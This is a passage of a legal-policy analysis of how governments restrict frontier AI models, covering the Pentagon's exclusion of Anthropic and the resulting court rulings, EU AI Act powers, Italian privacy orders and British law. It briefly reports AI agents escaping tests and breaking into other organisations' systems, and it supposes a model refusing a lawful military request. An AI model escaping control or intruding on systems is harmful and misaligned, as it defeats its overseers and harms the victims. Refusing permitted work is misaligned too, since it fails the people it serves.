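The Secretary must also send committees of Congress a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered and why they were not reasonably available. The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to conduct a risk assessment.

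Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, extends a similar power to the heads of civilian agencies and requires the same finding about less intrusive measures. But it refers to the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or manipulate a product. It normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the decision, though an agency can postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

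"Reasonably available" is a less demanding standard than the "least burdensome" test in the asbestos case. The department only had to consider alternatives it could realistically use.

### What the government wrote

Hegseth announced the designation on Friday 27 February and signed it on Tuesday 3 March. The department's reasons are in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, completed on Monday 2 March and that does not discuss less intrusive measures. Two other officials then recommended the designation and wrote that no such measures were reasonably available. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), they did not explain why or name any measures they had considered. Hegseth repeated their conclusion in his letter to Anthropic and in six identical letters to congressional committees.

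At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer conceded that the letters to Congress lacked the discussion the law requires, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had already decided on 27 February and that his staff were trying to "backfill" the procedure. Michael later declared that the department had considered less restrictive means but did not say which.

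Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that his office had taken over AI risk assessments in a reorganisation, but the department had not changed the regulation that assigned them to the intelligence under secretary. A negotiator in a bitter dispute is not the best person to judge whether a measure milder than exclusion would be enough.

The memo also contained a serious technical mistake. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that once the department had installed a model, the company could not reach it or see what the department asked it. The government did not dispute this in the California case and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The mistake matters for the choice of measure because an official who believes a supplier can switch off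 a product in use will naturally think that only removing it is safe.

### What the department could have done instead

The department's simplest alternative was to end the contract and buy from another supplier. Everyone agreed it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. In her March ruling, Judge Rita Lin wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

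The government replied that ending direct purchases from Anthropic would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. For example, a company might sell the department logistics software that runs on Claude, so Claude would still be in the department's systems. This is the best reason I can find for the designation, but Michael's memo did not include it.

Lin suggested that ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and cited one that generally bars contractors from subcontracts above $45,000 with a company that the government has suspended or debarred. I find this example less convincing than the rest of her analysis. Debarment normally applies across the whole government, so it would exclude Anthropic from more work than the designation did. It is milder mainly because the company gets notice and a hearing. The subcontracting rule also has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial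 products, which might allow some uses of Claude. A closer alternative would have been a clause in the department's contracts for weapons and command systems that forbade suppliers to build Claude into those systems.

If the concern was a tampered update, the department could have kept the version it had already tested and refused new ones. It controlled when a new model went into service, and both it and outside cloud companies tested each one first. Refusing updates would have left the department with an ageing model, but it could have used the time to find a replacement.

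The last possible alternative to the designation was a deal with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "I think we are very close here". The government later argued that even a signed contract would not have removed the danger, because Anthropic might secretly alter a model despite its promises. That position is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with Michael's email.

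### The government's case at its strongest

A military has to know that its tools will work. Suppose an officer asks Claude to rank approaching drones by the threat they pose, and Claude refuses because the request looks like choosing targets for an autonomous weapon. The officer may have only seconds to act, so switching to a new supplier next month would not help.

This can happen even if the supplier has no bad intentions. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, and nobody can predict every refusal by inspecting a model's weights. Testers could try ten thousand requests and still miss an important refusal. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their restrictions. Claude also refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in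 2025.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. He argues that private companies may decline the government's business, but those that accept it should not decide which lawful operations the government may carry out. The designation also left Anthropic free to sell to everyone else, so the department could see the designation as a customer's decision about its own equipment.

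Each piece of evidence can be answered. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security work, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The department also kept using Claude during the transition, but this is weaker evidence than Anthropic's supporters suggest, because a military may need months to safely replace a tool it depends on, even one it distrusts.

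I think the government had a strong case for keeping Claude out of weapons systems, including those built by other companies, but a much weaker case that nothing short of a designation would achieve this, because it never compared the options.

### How the courts treated the finding

Lin blocked all the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She called the department's statements about less intrusive measures "boilerplate". Because the record contained no discussion of alternatives, she inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without making the reasoned determination that section 3252 requires. The government argued that its procedural errors were harmless, meaning that they had not affected the result. Lin disagreed, reasoning that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information and that Congress might have responded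 differently to a proper explanation.

The March injunction may have changed little in practice. Bullock told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought it didn't affect the section 4713 designation, although he could also see the opposite reading. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, in a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

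The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court held that the Department of War had sufficiently shown that less restrictive alternatives were unavailable, and that its failure to follow the required pre-designation procedures was harmless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disputed Hegseth's finding that an immediate designation was the only reasonably available option.

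Two features of the ruling help explain how the majority could accept the same paperwork. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority also took a wider view of the danger, and this strongly influenced which alternatives seemed adequate. If the risk lies in how Anthropic trains Claude, it is present in every copy, and ending one contract leaves the copies inside other contractors' products in place. Milder precautions look ample if the risk is instead deliberate sabotage by an enemy, which Anthropic hardly seems to present.

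The majority also seems to have read one incident differently from Lin. Steptoe says the majority relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate Claude's terms of use. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with another company, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

The courts' other rulings are separate from those on less intrusive measures:

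| Issue | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Less intrusive measures | The department stated a conclusion without a reasoned determination | The department sufficiently showed that none was available |
| Skipped procedures | Not harmless | Harmless |
| Meaning of "risk" | Covert sabotage by an adversary; Anthropic did not qualify | A risk from any person, without hostile intent; Anthropic qualified |
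| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | No retaliation; the cause was a refused contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Claim rejected |

Section 3252 requires officials to consider alternatives even if they have no wish to punish a critic, and comparing the alternatives carefully would not excuse retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington over the meaning of "risk". According to Steptoe, she thought section 4713 requires malicious intent, as section 3252 does.

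The finding of harmless error is hard to reconcile with another recent D.C. Circuit decision. On 18 August, in a case about the Chinese company Hesai, the court said it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond would have had no effect. Lin relied on that passage nine days later. The two D.C. Circuit decisions may differ because the Hesai case concerned a different label, for Chinese military companies.

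On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The section 3252 designation remains blocked and the section 4713 designation remains in force, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The government needed to win under only one of the two statutes to exclude Anthropic. Mondaq notes that contractors do not have to remove Claude automatically, but must do so if a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

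### What carries over to safety orders

The dispute was about procurement, where a customer can always choose not to buy. That option doesn't work for a safety regulator, because if a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the government doesn't protect anyone by ending its own use of the model. A regulator's alternatives are measures such as filters, vetting and delayed release, and judging them takes technical evidence that the Defense Department didn't need.

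The department objected that Anthropic's model had too many restrictions, whereas a safety regulator would normally act because a model had too few. Neither ruling shows that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe, and the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "supply-chain risk" does not obviously affect what counts as a catastrophic risk under another law.

Deference is harder to predict. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing how the military equips itself during a conflict, and a Commerce Secretary who suspends a commercial chatbot might get less latitude. But if the danger were truly imminent, the Commerce Secretary would have a better excuse for a short explanation than Hegseth, who had allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. Lin accepted that genuine urgency can justify acting before the company has been heard, but she found no such urgency in this case.

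The mistake about the off switch is the part of this story most likely to recur, because officials will often know less about a frontier model than its developer does. A day's notice, with the memo attached, would probably have exposed the mistake. In an emergency, even giving the developer a few hours to correct the facts could improve the order. The developer might use that time to mislead officials, but officials could still issue the order if the developer's answer didn't convince them.

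A company that successfully challenges a poorly explained finding may also gain very little. Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation partly because it violated the substance of the statute. She distinguished cases in which courts had found only procedural errors and sent the decision back to the agency while leaving it in force. A developer whose only complaint was an unexplained finding might therefore stay suspended while officials wrote a better one, and a 45-day order might expire before they finished.

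### How much reasoning is enough

Officials can be required to make a finding in writing and still not explain it. Section 3252 went further by requiring a discussion of the alternatives, but only in a letter to Congress that the company might never see. A safety statute could require the explanation in the order itself and make the order lapse after a few days without one, so that the developer would not depend on a judge's view of whether the omission was harmless error.

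The Defense Department might have met Lin's objection on this point in one paragraph. It could have said that ending its own contract would leave Claude in other companies' products, that negotiating a clause in each contract would take too long, and that testing could not rule out a refusal in combat. Anthropic could have disputed each reason, and Lin would still have ruled against the department on other grounds, but the department would have compared the options before choosing one.

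Some figures would help justify a safety order. Suppose officials want to suspend a model because a bypass gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent. They might write that blocking accounts is inadequate because one answer is enough to reveal the method, that a new filter will take nine days, and that testers beat the existing filter in 14 of 20 attempts. They would then have to explain why 300 hospitals whose staff the developer had already vetted could not keep using the model, and they should exempt those hospitals if they have no reason.

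## What does proportionality require of European and British regulators?

The European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a frontier model, but the EU's AI Act offers little guidance on when it should. Most of the limits on this power come from older court cases about hormones, antibiotics and pesticides. In Britain, by contrast, the Supreme Court has applied a demanding test to an order against a single company, but Parliament has given ministers no specific power to stop a frontier model.

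### The route to an order under the AI Act

The Act's strictest duties fall on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, is presumed to pose such risk. Systemic risk also covers a broader range of harms than the American laws do. As CSIS notes, these include disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage.

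The European Commission acts through its AI Office, which usually begins by asking the developer for information. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* of the AI Act also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, but doesn't need its approval. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model.

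Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted on 20 July, evaluators can ask for the model's weights and for everything the developer's own employees can see. They can also have the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity. In its comments on the draft, CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of the technology trade group, asked for stronger protection of models' security. The concern is reasonable, because each extra copy of the weights could be stolen, and evaluators are harder to check without logs. The rules require only that access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Evaluators could often meet those objectives on the developer's own machines, without taking a copy of the weights.

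After that come the measures in the European Commission's *Article 93*, to which the July rules added an urgent one:

| Measure | Condition in the text | Evaluation needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (mainly documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU) | "Necessary and appropriate" | No |
| Risk mitigation | The same, plus "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" | Yes |
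| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Necessary and appropriate" | No |
| Urgent interim measures | A risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act | No |

Article 93 uses the word "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €60 billion, the maximum would be €1.8 billion.

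### A lower threshold for the harsher measure

"Serious" presumably refers to the size of the possible harm, and "substantiated" requires evidence, so a general worry about capable models would not be enough for a mitigation request. Neither word applies to requests for restriction, withdrawal or recall.

Read literally, this is backwards, because the harsher measure can be used sooner than the milder one. Suppose outside testers find on a Monday that a model will help people attack water-treatment plants, and the developer could block such requests by Wednesday with a filter. Before the AI Office could demand the filter as risk mitigation, it would have to consult the Board, get access to the model and finish an evaluation, which could take weeks. But the Commission could ask the developer on Monday afternoon to withdraw the model.

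The best answer is that withdrawing the model isn't "necessary" if a filter would be enough. The Commission could also use the word "restrict" to impose a milder measure, for example by asking the developer not to offer the model in the EU until the filter is running. That would get the filter installed without waiting for an evaluation. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman has described restriction, withdrawal and recall as steps for extreme cases, so the Commission doesn't seem to favour the literal reading. But the spokesman's remark isn't binding, and legislators could easily have written the higher threshold into the third item, as they did in the second.

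Another gap in the first item is that it leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can therefore use the first item to make a developer publish a summary of its training data, but not to make it carry out a proper risk assessment. It can fine the developer later for the missing assessment, but that is little help while the model is in use.

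Article 93 also contains no express condition about imminence, and it does not mention the customers who would lose the model.

### Dialogue and binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This is the closest the Act comes to a procedure for finding a less restrictive measure. It could produce commitments like those Anthropic made to the American government in June 2026, but without customers losing access to the model.

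The Commission can refuse an inadequate offer, and under the July rules it can reopen a closed case if the commitments fail or the developer breaks them. The main weakness is that the dialogue is optional and has no deadline, so officials in a hurry may skip it and a developer may use it to stall.

In a question-and-answer page on its powers, the European Commission describes informal compliance talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where talks are not sufficient. Starting with talks is sensible, but it is a policy that the Commission could change.

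### Interim measures

The July rules let the Commission act urgently if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the developer appears to have broken the Act.

This power is well suited to cases where a developer plans to release dangerous weights, because it can stop the release before anyone outside the company has the model. It would be less useful against a developer that had followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model, though the Commission could argue that a developer about to publish such weights had failed in its duty to mitigate the risk.

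The rule on interim measures sets no time limit and does not mention milder options. Interim measures under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, last for a specified period and can continue only as far as necessary. A developer could also question whether the power is valid. The Commission adopted the July rules under two articles of the AI Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines, and a temporary ban is not obviously a detail of either. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the rule only sets out how to use an existing power. If so, the Commission would be safer relying on Article 93 directly.

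Developers normally get a chance to respond before a measure takes effect. Article 94 of the *EU AI Act* gives them the rights set out in an earlier EU regulation on product checks, which include at least 10 working days to comment. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

### What the Commission has done since August

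The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By 26 August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which is probably wrong because Borak's report appeared three days earlier. Some of the requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

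The European Commission then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a press report that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

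On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

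The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a measure under Article 93.

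The Commission therefore spent about four months gathering information about incidents that were already over. That pace did little harm to lawful business, and a restriction would have been hard to justify without the answers, but the same pace would be far too slow for a danger still in progress. The AI Office has about 125 staff. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led negotiations on the Act, told AFP that this was nowhere near enough. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the New Indian Express article that quotes him, also reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos after the American export controls. An emergency order in one country can thus deprive another country's regulator of the evidence it needs to choose a moderate response.

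#### Models still in testing

Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the Act covers the Hugging Face attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Benifei and three colleagues argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) also argues that a model never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

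Regnier's position makes sense as policy, since a break-in hurts the victim just as much if the model was unreleased, but it is less secure as a reading of the Act. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. That exclusion might apply to agents that end up on another company's servers, but OpenAI had not meant to test them there. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the company's failure was in assessing risk during internal research.

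Even if the Act applies, its harshest measures are poorly suited to a model used only internally. A developer can't withdraw or recall a model it never supplied to anyone, and restricting its "making available on the market" wouldn't affect internal use. The Commission would need to request risk mitigation, such as tighter isolation of test systems, and it must evaluate the model before doing so.

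### *Fedesa* and the least onerous measure

The Commission must follow the general principles of EU law, including proportionality, even where the Act does not mention them. The usual starting point is *Fedesa* (C-331/88), which the European Court of Justice decided in 1990. The European Community had banned five hormones that farmers used to fatten cattle. Fedesa, a trade group for makers of animal medicines, and several companies challenged the ban, arguing that better information and labels on meat would have been enough.

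The court said that when several suitable measures are available, the authority must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. In the Monday example, the Commission would have to accept the filter if it protected people as well as withdrawal would. The Commission would also have to weigh the losses of customers, whom Article 93 does not mention, because those losses are among the disadvantages.

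But because the treaties had given the legislature political responsibilities in agricultural policy, the court would strike down a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. The legislature was entitled to think that labels would not be enough. The court added that the aims were important enough to justify even substantial financial losses for some traders.

Judges have decent reasons for this restraint. To decide whether labels would have worked as well as a ban, they would have had to estimate how many shoppers read them, how many farmers would cheat, and how much risk the public should accept. Judges can't redo the scientific assessment, and voters can't remove them if they get it wrong. But the restraint also means that an official can fail in the duty to choose the least onerous measure and still win in court, so long as the choice was not plainly unreasonable.

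A developer might persuade a court to review a decision under Article 93 more strictly than the legislation in *Fedesa*, because the Commission would be applying a statute to one company. EU courts also review serious interference with fundamental rights more strictly, as in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), where the Court of Justice struck down a law on storing everyone's telephone and internet records. But they usually give the Commission wide discretion over complex technical assessments, which would include assessing the danger of a frontier model.

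### *Pfizer* and incomplete science

In the 2002 precaution case, *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), the only company that made virginiamycin challenged the EU's ban on the antibiotic, which farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Governments feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had proved that this happened with virginiamycin, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that its use posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had first asked for action.

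The court upheld the ban but examined how the institutions had reached it. The institutions had to assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed, using independent experts. They could reject the committee's conclusion only if they gave reasons of comparable scientific weight, which they had done, mainly by relying on the committee's own findings and on reports from other expert bodies. The court also treated comparing costs and benefits as part of proportionality. It found that the costs did not make the ban disproportionate, because farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, even if meat became somewhat more expensive.

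The Commission could easily face the same situation with AI. If its scientific panel advised that a model posed no immediate danger and the Commission restricted the model anyway, a court might uphold the restriction, but the Commission would have to answer the panel's reasoning point by point.

The Commission can lose in court if it restricts a product without assessing the consequences. In May 2018, the EU's General Court upheld restrictions on three insecticides that can harm bees, in a case brought by Bayer and Syngenta. On the same day, in a case brought by BASF, it annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not compared the consequences of acting with those of not acting. American judges had faulted the dinoseb order for much the same reason. A Commission that wanted to withdraw a model would therefore be wise to record, even roughly,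 who would lose access and what they would use instead.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European governments used data-protection law to restrict AI companies before the AI Act applied. Italy's orders concerned privacy, so the harms were much smaller than those the Act's systemic-risk rules address, but the orders are still useful examples of how a regulator uses an urgent power.

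#### ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, and it took effect immediately. He cited the leak, but also the lack of a privacy notice, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, ChatGPT's false statements about real people, and OpenAI's failure to check users' ages.

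OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The order applied only to people in Italy, and a company can estimate a user's country from their internet address, so ChatGPT stayed available elsewhere. The American order of June 2026, which was based on nationality rather than location, cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's models.

The Garante's urgency is hard to defend for most of the complaints. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT without a proper privacy notice for four months, and another two weeks would have made little difference. The Garante's own conditions support this criticism. On 11 April it told OpenAI to take steps by the end of the month that included publishing a notice, asking users their age, and letting people object to the use of their data. But it gave the company until 30 September to introduce a real age-verification system. If the service could run for five months without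 that system, its absence was not a good reason for an immediate stop.

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. Other European authorities had similar concerns about ChatGPT but set up a joint task force without blocking it. In the Garante's favour, the block worked quickly. OpenAI made the first changes and returned to Italy on 28 April, and it is impossible to know whether a deadline alone would have worked as fast. The Garante also wrote down its conditions within two weeks, while Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied "until further notice".

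In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI objected that the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. That case was about the penalty, so it did not settle whether the emergency block had been proportionate.

#### DeepSeek

The Garante started more gently with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, where the company stored the data and whether it used them for training, and gave the company 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

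This order is easier to justify than the first, although it came two days into a 20-day period. A regulator can't negotiate safeguards with a company that denies it has to provide any. The regulator had already tried a milder measure, the request for information, and DeepSeek had in effect refused it.

Anyone could still download DeepSeek's weights, but this hardly mattered for privacy because a person who runs the model on their own computer sends no data to China. No court seems to have ruled on the DeepSeek order.

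### *Bank Mellat* and the singled-out company

British courts apply proportionality mainly in human-rights cases and where a statute calls for it. The leading case on a company shut out of a market is *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2013.

In October 2009 the Treasury ordered Britain's entire financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank. It acted under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, which allowed such orders against risks from nuclear proliferation but required them to be proportionate. The Treasury feared that people working on Iran's nuclear programme would use the bank to pay for equipment, and the bank had served two customers linked to the programme.

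The court asked questions much like those in the test German courts developed, including whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. It quashed the order by five votes to four. Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, accepted that the government's aim was very important, but he thought the evidence showed a danger from international banking in general. A customer could hide the purpose of a payment from any Iranian bank, however careful the bank was. Yet the Treasury had left Bank Mellat's competitors free to use the British market, and they could handle the same payments. Ministers had not explained why they treated Bank Mellat differently.

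Lord Reed, in dissent, thought the Treasury could reasonably close one route without closing them all, and he would have given ministers more discretion on national security. His argument is serious because a government that must act against everyone or no one may end up doing nothing. But it is strongest when the company chosen is more dangerous than the rest or harder to replace, and the majority had seen no adequate evidence that Bank Mellat was either.

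The court also held, by a separate majority of six to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order. The bank later claimed billions of dollars in damages, and the government settled the claim in 2019.

The ruling would make a British version of the June order on Fable 5 harder to defend. If independent tests confirmed Anthropic's claim that rival models could find the same flaws, the minister would need a reason for restricting only one developer. Proof that the bypass unlocked more in Fable than in its rivals would be a good reason. Having received a report about Fable first might justify a restriction of a few days, but not an open-ended ban.

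### Court orders under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 contains the most carefully graduated British power to cut off an internet service. The regulator, Ofcom, can't impose these orders itself and has to ask a court. There are two main kinds:

- a **service restriction order** makes other businesses, such as payment companies and advertisers, stop supporting the service;
- an **access restriction order** makes internet providers or app stores block people in Britain from reaching it.

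Ofcom normally has to show that the service is in continuing breach of a duty under the Act. It must also show that the company has ignored an earlier decision or penalty, that it would probably ignore one, or that the risk of harm justifies going to court without one. For an access restriction order, Ofcom must also judge that cutting off supporting services would not be enough to prevent significant harm. Parliament therefore requires Ofcom to rule out the milder order before seeking the harsher one, which is roughly what Lieu claims for his Kill Switch Act.

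The court then decides whether the order is appropriate to prevent harm to people in the United Kingdom and proportionate to the risks. It must take into account the rights of the company, the businesses that would carry out the order, and British users. Neither of the House bills nor Article 93 gives users this protection. If the likely harm is too serious to wait for proof of a breach, the court can make an interim order, which ends on a fixed date or when the court decides the full application.

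These powers would do little against a dangerous frontier model. The Act covers services where users share content with one another, search engines and pornography sites, so it applies to some chatbots but not to models as such. Its duties concern illegal content and material harmful to children. The Act was not designed to deal with a model that breaks into a company's servers during a test, and a court order to app stores would not stop such a model.

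### Whether Britain has a frontier AI bill

The British government has not introduced a frontier AI bill, so no government bill contains a power to suspend or restrict a frontier model. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek suitable legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own AI bill in the House of Lords in March 2025. It would have created an AI authority, but not an emergency power to stop a model. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has no statutory power to order a developer to do anything.

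In an emergency, a British minister would have to ask the developer to cooperate, stretch a law written for another purpose, or go to Parliament. A new statute could borrow the Online Safety Act's two-stage test and its consideration of users' interests. It would also have the same practical limit, since most frontier developers are American. Britain could order its own internet providers, app stores and data centres to cut off a model, but British hospitals and companies would then lose access while the model kept running everywhere else. If the model attacks computers over the internet, Britain could bear most of the burden of a suspension and get very little protection.

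## Who must prove the case, and who can check it?

Bank Mellat won its case in June 2013, more than three and a half years after the Treasury had shut it out of the British market. Even a demanding proportionality test is of little use to a company that can't get a judge to apply it in time. The result may also depend on which side has to prove its facts, even when the severity of the harm and the losses to customers are the same. Suppose a regulator believes that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the developer denies it, and three days of testing don't settle the question. The model stays online if the government has to prove the danger, but goes offline if the developer has to prove that the model is safe.

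### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The Secretary of Commerce can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to respond and a chance to fix the problem. If the Secretary determines in writing that the danger is too imminent for that, the chance to fix the problem comes promptly after the order. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so the 90 minutes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic in June might be enough.

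The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. The Secretary can't issue a second order against the same activity on the same facts, although a newly discovered bypass would probably count as a new fact.

The Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional order is still in force, and must support it with a full written finding. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the hearing decision must come first. Because the provisional order lapses on day 45 whether or not that decision is ready, the Secretary has a reason to meet the 30-day deadline. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times on new findings.

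A developer that has fixed the fault can apply for rescission at any time and is entitled to an answer within 14 days, which may be faster than a hearing. The Secretary can summarily refuse a repeat application that contains nothing new.

Customers would learn little from the government during the first stage, because the Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions but need not publish provisional ones. A hospital that lost access to the model on the first day might have only the developer's account of why. Committees of Congress receive a copy of every order within three days.

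A developer that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and every day counts as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully violates an order faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. A developer can't defend itself in an enforcement case by arguing that a final order was invalid, so it has to obey the order while it sues.

### How strong the evidence must be

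At the hearing the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase. Federal procurement rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor suspected of misconduct, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that the misconduct occurred. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit compared this standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. To exclude a contractor for years, an agency normally needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not.

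Suppose the test results leave a 35 per cent chance that a model can carry out a dangerous attack. That falls short of a preponderance of the evidence, but it might be adequate evidence. The lower standard makes sense for an order that lasts a few weeks and could prevent many deaths, but less so for a third or fourth renewal, when the Secretary has had months to run better tests.

The burden of proof also applies only at the hearing. If the developer doesn't ask for one, the Secretary has to write a finding but never has to defend it before a hearing officer. The bill sets no standard of proof for renewals, but it requires people injured in a catastrophe who sue a licensed auditor to show "clear and convincing evidence" of wilful misconduct. Congress could follow the procurement rules' approach and require a preponderance of the evidence for every final order.

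A committee hearing would be a natural place to settle this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with others for a floor vote in December.

### What the courts could review

Courts could not hear an ordinary challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary never does, the suspension ends by day 45 and may never get ordinary court review. A Secretary with weak evidence might therefore prefer not to issue a final order. If a developer and its customers together lost $20 million a day, they would lose $900 million over 45 days without a ruling on whether the order was justified.

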